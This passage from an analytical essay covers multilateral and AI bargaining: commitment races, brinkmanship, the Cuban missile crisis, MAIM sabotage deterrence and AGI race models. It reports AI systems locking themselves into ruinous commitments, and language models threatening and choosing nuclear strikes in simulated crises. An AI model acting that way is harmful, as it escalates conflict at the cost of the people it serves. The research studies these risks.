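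When more than two parties bargain, the voting rule affects how much harm commitments can do. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* examines groups whose members can vow to reject any proposal that gives them too little. If everyone must agree, a wasteful equilibrium is always possible. Under any majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient, probably because a majority can leave out a member who demands too much. Rival vows should therefore be less dangerous on a company board that votes by majority than in a treaty negotiation where every state has a veto.

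### The rush to commit first

If the first visible commitment wins, both sides will want to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this could be dangerous among advanced AI systems. He considers agents that judge an action only by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent bullies others when it expects them to submit, and submits to credible threats, however unfair. It yields to any commitment it knows about when it chooses, so to be first, a side must get its commitment noticed before the other side decides.

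Agents in this position may commit before they have thought enough. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. If one feels entitled to 50 of 100 points and the other to 60, they could lose all 100 over a 10-point disagreement.

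Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might bind themselves while still too naive to foresee this. They would benefit collectively from learning more before committing, but individually from committing sooner. He answers the objection that ruinous fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that an AI could bind itself by altering its code, that some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against, and that they might worry less about their reputations. No one has observed any of this in practice, and he was not certain that the problem is a big one.

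His argument assumes that agents give in to any commitment they discover. If A will predictably refuse unfair demands, as under Yudkowsky's rule, B gains little by rushing to commit to one. But this works only if B learns of the policy before committing, so some pressure to hurry remains. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, proposed that a superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

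The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* divides bargaining between two AI systems into two phases. In the first, the systems decide which commitments to make, when to make them, and what to learn about each other. This phase ends at time T, the first moment when each knows the program the other will follow. In the second, they exchange demands and either agree or carry out whatever they had planned in case talks failed. The systems may choose their programs at different times and have inaccurate beliefs about each other, so their programs may be incompatible.

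Before T, a system may deliberately prevent itself from learning about the other's commitments. It might do this if it wants to follow a sophisticated program that it cannot yet credibly adopt, and fears that its rival will commit to a high demand in the meantime. The rival has less reason to make that commitment if the system won't learn of it. Schelling noticed the same advantage in being unreachable by messages. But if both sides block this information, they can easily adopt incompatible programs.

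### Conditional commitments and waiting

A party can make its commitment depend on the other side's. In an example from *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a system demands everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. Two systems with this program would split the prize evenly, but such a system would fight a rival that had already committed to demanding 70 percent.

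The program could punish only rivals that had checked it before committing to their own demands. This would spare rivals that had committed in ignorance, but it would also give rivals a reason not to check. Punishing both kinds of rival would remove that incentive but lead to some wars that no one intended.

A reader commenting on the same model suggests making the punishment proportionate. Suppose both sides commit to 51 points. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, so they lose 6 points between them instead of 100. By the same formula, if both demand *D*, each keeps 200 − 3*D*, which is 20 points when both demand 60. The method turns small disagreements about fairness into small losses, but both sides still end up with nothing if each demands two-thirds of the prize or more.

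Waiting can help more. In the earlier example, suppose B attempts to commit and A waits to see the result. If B's attempt sticks, A takes 30. If it fails, A can make its own attempt, worth 50 + 20*q*. A then averages 50 − 20*q*², compared with 50 − 50*q*² if it attempts at the same time as B. At *q* = 0.8, A averages about 37 points by waiting and 18 by attempting at the same time. Waiting is better even when *q* is below 0.4, where abstaining would be a mistake. B still does better by going first, with an average of 50 + 20*q*², so both sides still have some reason to hurry. But they never lose the whole prize, as long as A can tell whether B's commitment has stuck.

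AI could make it easier to tell whether a government will carry out a commitment. A government cannot prove what it will do in a crisis, but it could let a rival's experts inspect the AI system that will decide. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions fine-tuning, which would train a system to follow a commitment, and interpretability tools, which could help others check what the system has learned. However, the paper presents these as capabilities that AI systems might develop, and it assumes for simplicity that every commitment is fully credible.

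Inspectors would also need to know that they were examining the copy that would take charge, and that its owner would not retrain or replace it soon afterward. Altering code is a quick way to bind an AI, as Kokotajlo says, but whoever controls the code can usually undo the change just as quickly. A trusted third party could hold the controls to prevent this. Without such an arrangement, AI does more to speed up commitments than to make them easier to verify.

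Commitments that are quick to make and slow to verify are dangerous, because both parties can bind themselves before either can check on the other. A compulsory delay before commitments became binding would give them time to notice a clash, if someone could enforce it. Instant verification would also prevent most accidental clashes, since the slower party would see that the other had committed first and accept its 30 points, although a slower party that would accept no less than 35 would still destroy the prize.

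## Bluff and brinkmanship: testing a threat under uncertainty

Suppose B threatens to destroy the prize unless A gives it a share, but has not visibly committed to carrying out the threat. B may prefer destruction to losing everything, or it may be bluffing, and A has to respond without knowing which.

### Whether to call the bluff

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to A and a sincere B would settle for 20. A bluffer would also take 20, so offering 20 guarantees A 80. If A offers nothing, it keeps all 100 when B is bluffing and gets zero when B is sincere. If *p* is the chance that B is sincere, refusing is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average. A should therefore offer 20 if it thinks *p* is above 0.2, because refusing is then worth less than 80.

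The threshold rises with the size of B's demand. If B demands 60 points, A should refuse unless the chance that B is sincere, *p*, is at least 60 percent. The threshold falls if destruction would also hurt A elsewhere. If that other damage is 900 points, refusing B's demand for 20 is worth 100 − 1,000*p*, and A should give in even if *p* is only 2 percent. This is why governments take nuclear threats seriously even when they think the other side is probably bluffing.

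Conceding also attracts bluffers. If 10 of 100 parties in B's position are sincere and A concedes to everyone who makes a threat, the other 90 will make threats too. Only one threat in ten is then sincere, so A should stop conceding. But if A never concedes, nobody has a reason to bluff, so every threat is sincere and A should concede.

The only stable outcome lies in between. If 40 of the 90 bluff, one threat in five is sincere, and A does equally well by paying or refusing. A must then pay just often enough that bluffers gain nothing on average. If a bluffer loses 5 points in embarrassment when A refuses, A pays 20 percent of the time, so it refuses eight of the ten sincere parties, and they destroy the prize. If a bluffer lost 20 points instead, A could pay half the time without encouraging more bluffs, and only five sincere parties would destroy the prize. Penalties for empty threats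 therefore protect the sincere parties as well as A.

If at least 20 of the 100 parties are sincere, everyone can make the threat and A should still pay them all.

### Imitating an obstinate bargainer

A can wait before deciding, in the hope of learning more. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, show why it may learn little at first. As in Abreu and Pearce's later model, each side has a small chance of being an obstinate type that never changes its demand, and is otherwise rational and impatient. A rational party does best by imitating an obstinate one, because once it shows any flexibility, it ends up conceding to the other side's demand. Two rational parties can therefore each wait a long time for the other to give in.

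Suppose A and B each demand 60 points out of 100, each has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, and a month's delay reduces the value of any deal by about 10 percent. B could concede now and take 40 points. Waiting a month would reduce that by about 4 points, so B will wait only if A has about a 20 percent chance of giving in that month, which would give B another 20 points. A is in the same position, so each side concedes at a rate of about 20 percent a month, and each grows more convinced that the other is truly obstinate. After 15 months, any rational party has given in. A rational party averages 40 points, the same as if it had conceded on the first day and 10 fewer than it would have received from an even split.

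Small differences in reputation have large effects. If A's chance of being obstinate is only 1 percent, A concedes at the start 80 percent of the time, and a rational B averages 56 points. B would also gain if A were less patient, but would lose some of its advantage if it demanded more. *Reputational Bargaining* describes a result by Roger Myerson that when both sides are patient and only one might be obstinate, that one gets almost everything it demands.

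Abreu and Gul also find that the delay disappears as the chance of obstinacy approaches zero, if each side could be any of a wide range of obstinate types. The shares then depend on patience, and a party half as impatient as its rival gets twice as much. When Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer introduced obstinate types into laboratory bargaining in *Bargaining and reputation* (2023), participants copied their demands.

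An obstinate type resembles a party that prefers destruction, in that it would rather wait forever than accept less. But in Abreu and Gul's model the prize loses value gradually, whereas B may be able to destroy an AI project in a day. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* comes closer to this situation by adding a deadline that could arrive at any time. Rational parties again imitate obstinate ones, and they accept a growing risk that time will run out before either gives in. A and B may face such a deadline, since neither can be sure when A's lead will become decisive.

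### Threats that leave something to chance

A party that fears destruction can still use it as a threat by risking it instead of promising it. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* describes Schelling's example of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the jump would kill both. The article also quotes a similar example, set on a cliff edge, in which one of the pair dances closer and closer to the edge. He only has to convince his rival that he will accept a higher risk of falling than his rival will.

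In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) described brinkmanship as "the threat that leaves something to chance." In a nuclear crisis, a government can send ships towards a rival's ships or put bombers on alert. A collision or a nervous local commander might then start a nuclear war that the government would not choose.

Powell turned this idea into formal models of nuclear crises. In a typical version, two states take turns, and each can give in, attack, or slightly raise the risk of disaster and leave the next decision to its rival. If both knew how much risk the other would tolerate, the less resolute state would give in immediately and there would be no crisis. Crises happen because neither knows this, so each holds out in the hope that the other is less resolute. The more resolute state does not always win, because the less resolute one may overestimate its chances and hold out,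 or may convince its rival to back down first.

### Critical risk

The highest risk a party will tolerate depends on how it values three outcomes. If it stands firm, it suffers disaster with probability *r* and otherwise wins, for an average of (1 − *r*) × win + *r* × disaster. Setting this equal to the value of conceding gives its critical risk:

(win − concede)/(win − disaster).

A party that values winning at 100, conceding at 0 and disaster at −100 has a critical risk of 100/200, or 0.5. It should concede if the chance of disaster is higher than that. If it valued disaster at −900, its critical risk would be only 0.1.

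If B values winning at 100, conceding at −100 and disaster at −50, its critical risk is 200/150, or about 1.33. No probability can be higher than 1, so B would stand firm even if disaster were certain.

Brinkmanship against such a party makes disaster more likely without making B any more willing to concede. A has to make conceding better for B instead. If a guarantee raised the value of conceding from −100 to 0, B's critical risk would fall to 0.67. If a larger share then raised it to 50, the critical risk would fall to 0.33. Pressure could then work, because B would have something to lose. A should therefore make an acceptable offer before it applies pressure. Otherwise B might destroy the prize before learning of a deal it would have taken.

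B can use brinkmanship too. If A's critical risk is 0.5 and B's is above 1, B may hold out for much more than its minimum acceptable share, knowing that A will back down first.

A might still want to use some pressure to identify bluffers. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is sincere and values disaster at −100. A applies pressure for a week, which would make half of all bluffers give up, and then offers B 20 points if B has not given up. This saves A 20 points in 40 percent of cases, or 8 points on average. But a disaster would leave A with −100 instead of an average of 88, so the test is worthwhile only if it has less than about a 4 percent chance of causing one. If A valued disaster at −10,000, the limit would be below 0.1 percent. A should usually meet a modest demand instead of testing it when destruction would be catastrophic for A too.

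Governments that tried to deter a rival's AI project with increasingly severe sabotage, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would face the same problem if the rival saw losing the project as worse than war.

### The Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop further weapons from reaching Cuba and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles already there. The ships could raise the risk of war without starting one, and they left Khrushchev to decide whether to challenge them, but they could not remove the missiles. Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back, but work on the missile sites continued.

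According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even". If he valued a Soviet withdrawal at 100 and backing down at 0, he would have needed a critical risk of at least one third to stand firm at those odds. He would then have had to value war at −200 or better, which is hard to believe of a nuclear war. He may have exaggerated the odds, expected any war to stay limited, or been more willing to compromise than he seemed.

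Some of the danger came from events that neither leader had ordered. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured attacking an anti-aircraft missile site if this happened, but he chose to wait. The same day, another U-2 pilot lost his way near the North Pole and strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect him.

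Also on 27 October, the crews of American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other submariners have disputed parts of this story, so it is unclear how close the captain came to firing.

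These incidents support Schelling's claim that a crisis can get out of control without anyone choosing war. But they also expose a weakness in brinkmanship, which requires each side to judge how much risk it is adding. Kennedy could not account for a nuclear torpedo if he did not know about it. Three incidents that each had a 5 percent chance of starting a war would together have had about a 14 percent chance.

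The crisis ended with concessions from both sides. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and on the evening of 27 October his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this offer secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In terms of the formula, Kennedy had lowered Khrushchev's critical risk by making it less painful to concede.

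The offer about Turkey may not have changed Khrushchev's mind. Soviet records suggest that before Dobrynin's report arrived, he had already told his colleagues they should retreat. Kennedy may have been willing to go further. Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the United Nations to propose a public trade of the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba. Nobody knows whether he would have used it.

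Keeping Kennedy's concession secret made other governments less likely to try similar threats. But it also left the public believing for years that he had won by firmness alone, a dangerous lesson for anyone facing a rival that prefers destruction to defeat. Kennedy and Khrushchev both preferred concessions to nuclear war, so the Cuban Missile Crisis did not test how to bargain with such a rival. In his letter to Khrushchev, Castro came closer to preferring destruction to defeat, but he did not control the missiles.

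### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can use language models to simulate many more nuclear crises than history provides. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, each model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The more aggressive side usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game.

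At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, although King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be anything from a warning to a strike, the other de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Gemini once threatened to attack its opponent's population centres, adding that "we either win together or perish together".

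Payne's instructions gave the models reasons to act as if they preferred destruction to conceding. In one scenario, he told them that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leaders and the end of the nation's independence. If conceding is as bad as disaster, the critical risk is 1 for any player. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, each time in one of these two scenarios. The results are therefore better evidence of how models respond to extreme stakes than of what they would prefer without such instructions.

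Deadlines also changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no fixed deadline, but won six of eight when there was. In one of those eight, it announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but used only conventional forces. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not following through and predicted another conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini's prediction was reasonable given its opponent's record, but bluffs made with plenty of time left were poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 would do when it was about to lose.

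GPT-5.2 did not choose all-out war in that game. An accident turned the tactical strikes into an attack on cities, because Payne had included random accidents that replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the study because accidents could only escalate and happened 46 times in 21 games. The criticism is fair as a point about the models' intentions. However, a player is supposed to consider the danger of accidental escalation before trying brinkmanship, and the models kept approaching all-out war anyway.

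Other researchers question whether the aggression came from the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models learn it from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the game caused it. In their version, models set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they found ways to avoid war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. Their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the choice of moves, and they ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell which difference mattered.

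Larger experiments in which models make a single decision suggest that they threaten nuclear attacks much more readily than they carry them out. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear choices in only three models. For GPT-5.2, the increase was about 4 percentage points, much smaller than its change under Payne's deadlines.

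Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, obtained much higher launch rates by telling models to win a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language. Claude Opus 4.6, prompted in English, never launched when the sides were level or it was ahead, but did so 90 percent of the time when it would otherwise lose. Because the opponent could not retaliate, these models could destroy a rival to avoid defeat without accepting their own destruction. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, its launch rate in a game it was already winning fell from 93 to 37 percent.

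Newer models also respond to how researchers frame a dispute. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a game about sovereignty over Greenland, in which all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more after prompts that encouraged coercion. But the game counted economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation, so this is weak evidence about nuclear war. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with people in geopolitical simulations and found that the models' choices were most like people's in the first round and mostly diverged after that. A model may therefore be a poor guide to how a human government will behave late in a crisis.

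One run also doesn't reliably show what the same model will do next time. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If B relied on such a model for advice, A could run an identical copy and still not know whether B's threat was a bluff.

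## Preventive sabotage when a rival is about to pull ahead

The side about to fall behind might attack even if neither side had any doubts about the other. Powell argued in 2006 that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war even without bluffing or misunderstanding. The side about to become stronger would like to offer concessions in exchange for peace, but it cannot bind itself to keep making them once it no longer has to.

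### A shift too fast to pay for

Suppose A and B divide 100 points in each of eleven periods, or 1,100 in total. If they go to war, the winner gets all the points from then on. B would win a war now with probability 0.5 and lose 50 points by fighting, so war now is worth 550 − 50 = 500 points to B. But A is about to pull ahead, and from the second period B's chance of winning will be only 0.15. A war over the remaining 1,000 points would then be worth 150 − 50 = 100 to B, and A would have no reason to give B more than that to keep the peace. If B waits, it gets at most 100 points now and about 100 later, which is less than 500. B therefore attacks now, even though both sides know all these numbers.

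A would willingly make concessions to avoid this. If A would also lose 50 points in a war, fighting is worth 500 points to A. Giving B all of today's 100 points and 41 points in each later period would leave B with 510 and A with 590, so both would do better than by fighting. But B can foresee that next period A could cut B's share from 41 points to 10, and that B would then be too weak to resist.

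The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A can hand over at most 100 points per period, so it can offset a fall of at most 100 points per period in the value of war to B. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, war next period would still be worth 400 points to B, and receiving 100 points today would be just enough to keep B at peace. If the chance fell from 0.5 all the way to 0.15, but in seven equal steps of 0.05, A could still prevent a war by giving B all 100 points in the first period, 90 in the second, 80 in the third and so on.

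Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory. A lead in AI is also a source of power, because whoever keeps the larger part of it can use it to get more.

His argument conflicts with a suggestion by the political scientist Sarah Kreps in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, murky period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Openness would prevent some misjudgements, but if the shift in power is real, a faster race would leave A less time to compensate B.

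### How MAIM is supposed to work

MAIM is an attempt to turn B's temptation to attack into a stable form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reduce the argument to four steps, in which the United States is ahead and China is behind:

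1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, even those with nuclear weapons.
2. China would rather risk war than be dominated.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
4. The two therefore settle on limited development, and neither tries to race ahead.

The threat of sabotage is meant to maintain this settlement. B spies on A's projects and makes clear which ones it will not tolerate. If A goes ahead anyway, B begins with small covert disruptions, such as spoiling a training run. B can then escalate to open cyberattacks, to strikes on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A has a chance to stop at each stage.

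*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the plan against its critics. The clearest line it proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and so design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss these lines with each other, avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic, and eventually allow inspections.

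Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, whereas MAIM requires B to act first, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore dismiss some of the usual comparisons with nuclear deterrence. B doesn't need weapons that would survive an attack, because it isn't waiting for one. It must still notice a dangerous project in time, damage it badly enough to matter, and avoid starting a war it would regret.

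### Noticing in time

B can see a missile launch but might miss an underground data centre or a training run spread across many sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that even if A works in the open, outsiders may be unable to tell how dangerous its AI would be as a weapon. A's own developers may not know either. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training.

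Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. They also think security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable state could find out what it wanted. For now, this is a good answer to the worry about secret sites, but a weaker one to the worry about judging a model's abilities, because stealing a developer's test results doesn't help much if the developer is unsure what they mean.

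Inspections would help, and under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade A to accept them. The MIRI essay calls this circular, since B needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. B could threaten A's other industries instead, but A would have good reason to resist that as blackmail.

Deciding when A has gone too far is also hard. A can let AI do slightly more of the research each month, so no single step seems to justify an attack. If B waits for full automation, it may have very little time left to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence, while the MIRI essay takes seriously the possibility that B would have too little time to notice and respond. A government that expects only a few days' warning has to attack earlier, when its evidence is worse.

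Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line does not have to be precise to deter rivals. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas companies automate their research for ordinary commercial reasons and would not know from a vague line when to stop.

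### How long the damage lasts

If A can repair the damage, sabotage only postpones B's problem. The MIRI essay notes that developers closely monitor a model's performance during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In simulation exercises about a superintelligence race, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects have continued more slowly.

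In the earlier example, suppose that each period of delay lets B keep 50 points instead of 10, and that B loses 50 points by attacking. The attack is then worthwhile for B only if it causes a delay of at least two periods.

The threat of sabotage may not deter A, even if attacking is worthwhile for B. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose success is worth 100 points to A and the project costs 10. If halting is worth nothing to A, it should go ahead unless it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If A could get 50 points from an agreement to hold back, any chance above 40 percent would deter it. The threat therefore works much better when B also offers A something for stopping.

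Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if A keeps going. B's threats could steer A away from the riskiest research methods and force it to spend money on protection, and A would reveal its intentions by ignoring them. This defence is reasonable, but these benefits are much weaker than the outcome in the fourth step of the original argument, in which neither side races.

The best recent evidence about recovery comes from the Gulf. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for completing repairs. The damage in Bahrain affected several sites and effectively put Amazon's whole Bahrain region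 out of service, Haranas reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

A six-month delay could decide an AI race, since Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States. But an AI developer with several large sites could move its work to the others if one were attacked, much as Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions. To stop a rival for six months, a saboteur would probably have to hit most of the rival's large data centres at about the same time.

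The threat of further attacks may also discourage investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi and planned eventually to take a fifth of its capacity. By September it still had not signed a lease. MSN reports that the deal appears to have stalled, but OpenAI has not explained why.

Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) links Iran's attacks on data centres to a strategy of answering military force with economic pain, which also led Iran to attack refineries and tourist attractions. Iran was not trying to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI. Ukraine may have been aiming at Russia's AI plans when it struck data centres there, but Russia was already far behind. Both countries were already at war when they attacked. The attacks show that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair, but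 they are poor evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a strike in peacetime.

### When sabotage becomes mutual destruction

If B spoils a single training run, A loses some time and B loses very little, so B could do this without preferring mutual destruction to losing control over AI. Sabotage becomes mutual destruction when both sides lose more from A's response, or the war that follows, than they could have gained from AI.

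If B sabotages A's AI projects to keep A from pulling ahead, retaliation could lead to mutual destruction. If A wrecks B's data centres in return, and the two go on to attack the chip factories they both depend on, neither will have much advanced AI left to control. The conflict could also spread beyond AI. The MIRI essay argues that because sabotage only delays A, B would probably also have to threaten to punish A by attacking targets unrelated to AI. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be more provocative than a cyberattack.

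If A keeps rebuilding, B has to keep attacking, which adds to the danger. If each attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a war, the chance that six attacks will start one is 47 percent.

B might be willing to spoil training runs but not to fight a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If A knew that B would not fight a nuclear war, it could threaten severe retaliation for even minor sabotage and expect B to back down. MAIM's last and most destructive threats are credible only if B prefers ruin to losing control, or if A cannot rule this out.

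Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are mostly describing the dangers of the race itself. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Known lines and gradual steps would at least give A a chance to stop before that happened.

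Powell's argument supports the somewhat counterintuitive recommendation to leave AI projects partly vulnerable. If B is confident that it can still stop A next year, it has less reason to attack this year. But if A is about to move its data centres out of B's reach, B has to act now or lose the chance.

Their position on secrecy is less convincing. They say that MAIM works even if A cannot tell who sabotaged it, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter A. But they also want early attacks to signal that A has crossed a line. A cannot learn from an anonymous attack whose line it crossed, or even that the failure was deliberate.

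### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Fear of losing the race can also make states deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states competing to deploy AGI. The leader spends *I* to deploy. With probability π, the system is safe and the leader gets a prize worth *V*. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe and each state loses *D*. In the simplest version, the follower spends nothing and wins nothing.

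Leading is then worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and following is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose a state loses 10 points by deploying a system, the system is safe with probability 0.5, and each state would lose 90 points in a catastrophe. Leading is better than following once the prize exceeds 20, because half the prize is then more than the 10 points lost by deploying. But the leader expects to gain overall only if half the prize also exceeds the expected loss of 45 from a catastrophe, so the prize has to be above 110. Tan calls the range between 20 and 110 the "suicide region". If the prize is 60, the leader expects to lose 25 points and the follower 45. Each state would rather lead than follow, but both would be better off if nobody deployed.

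If the catastrophe would cost 180 points instead of 90, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises from 110 to 200. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race just by convincing governments that the danger was greater than they had thought. Nuclear war is different in his account, because a state that refrains from a first strike avoids the disaster. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if the prize were worth more than 110 points.

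The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger. Tan uses the same π in both payoffs, as if the other state would deploy an equally risky system at the same moment. But in his model safety improves with research time, so a rival that took longer would deploy a safer system. The rival might also choose not to deploy. The table shows how the threshold for deploying changes with what a state expects its rival to do, assuming both states get zero if neither deploys.

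| What the state expects if it waits | Smallest prize that makes deploying better, if a catastrophe costs 90 | The same, if a catastrophe costs 180 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival deploys at once, and its system is less safe (0.4) | 2 | Any prize |
| The rival deploys at once, and its system is equally safe (0.5) | 20 | 20 |
| The rival deploys later, and its system is safer (0.7) | 56 | 92 |
| There is an even chance that nobody deploys | 65 | 110 |
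| Nobody deploys | 110 | 200 |

The size of the potential catastrophe affects whether a state should wait or hurry, unless its rival would immediately deploy an equally safe system. A worse catastrophe gives the state more reason to wait if waiting makes the world safer, but more reason to hurry if it thinks its rival is more careless. Tan calls this extra incentive to hurry the "saviour premium" and sees it in AI company leaders who say they must stay ahead of less responsible competitors. Both sides can feel it at once, although at least one must be wrong about who is more careful.

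Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their states are deciding whether to start a race, while his are already in one and each assumes the other will continue. The models therefore differ mainly in what each state expects its rival to do, which inspections could change. Tan agrees that inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, but near the end, an inspection that revealed a rival about to succeed could set off a sprint. This is one reason he would also give the follower part of the prize.

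The follower in Tan's model can only watch, although a real one could attack. Suppose the follower loses 10 points by attempting sabotage that has an even chance of preventing deployment. Its expected loss falls from 45 points to 10 + 22.5 = 32.5, so sabotage is worthwhile, and would be even more so if the catastrophe meant a loss of 180 points. The catastrophe does not affect the choice between leading and following, but it gives the follower a strong reason to stop the leader, even if the follower doesn't care who wins.

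### Whether the lead would be decisive

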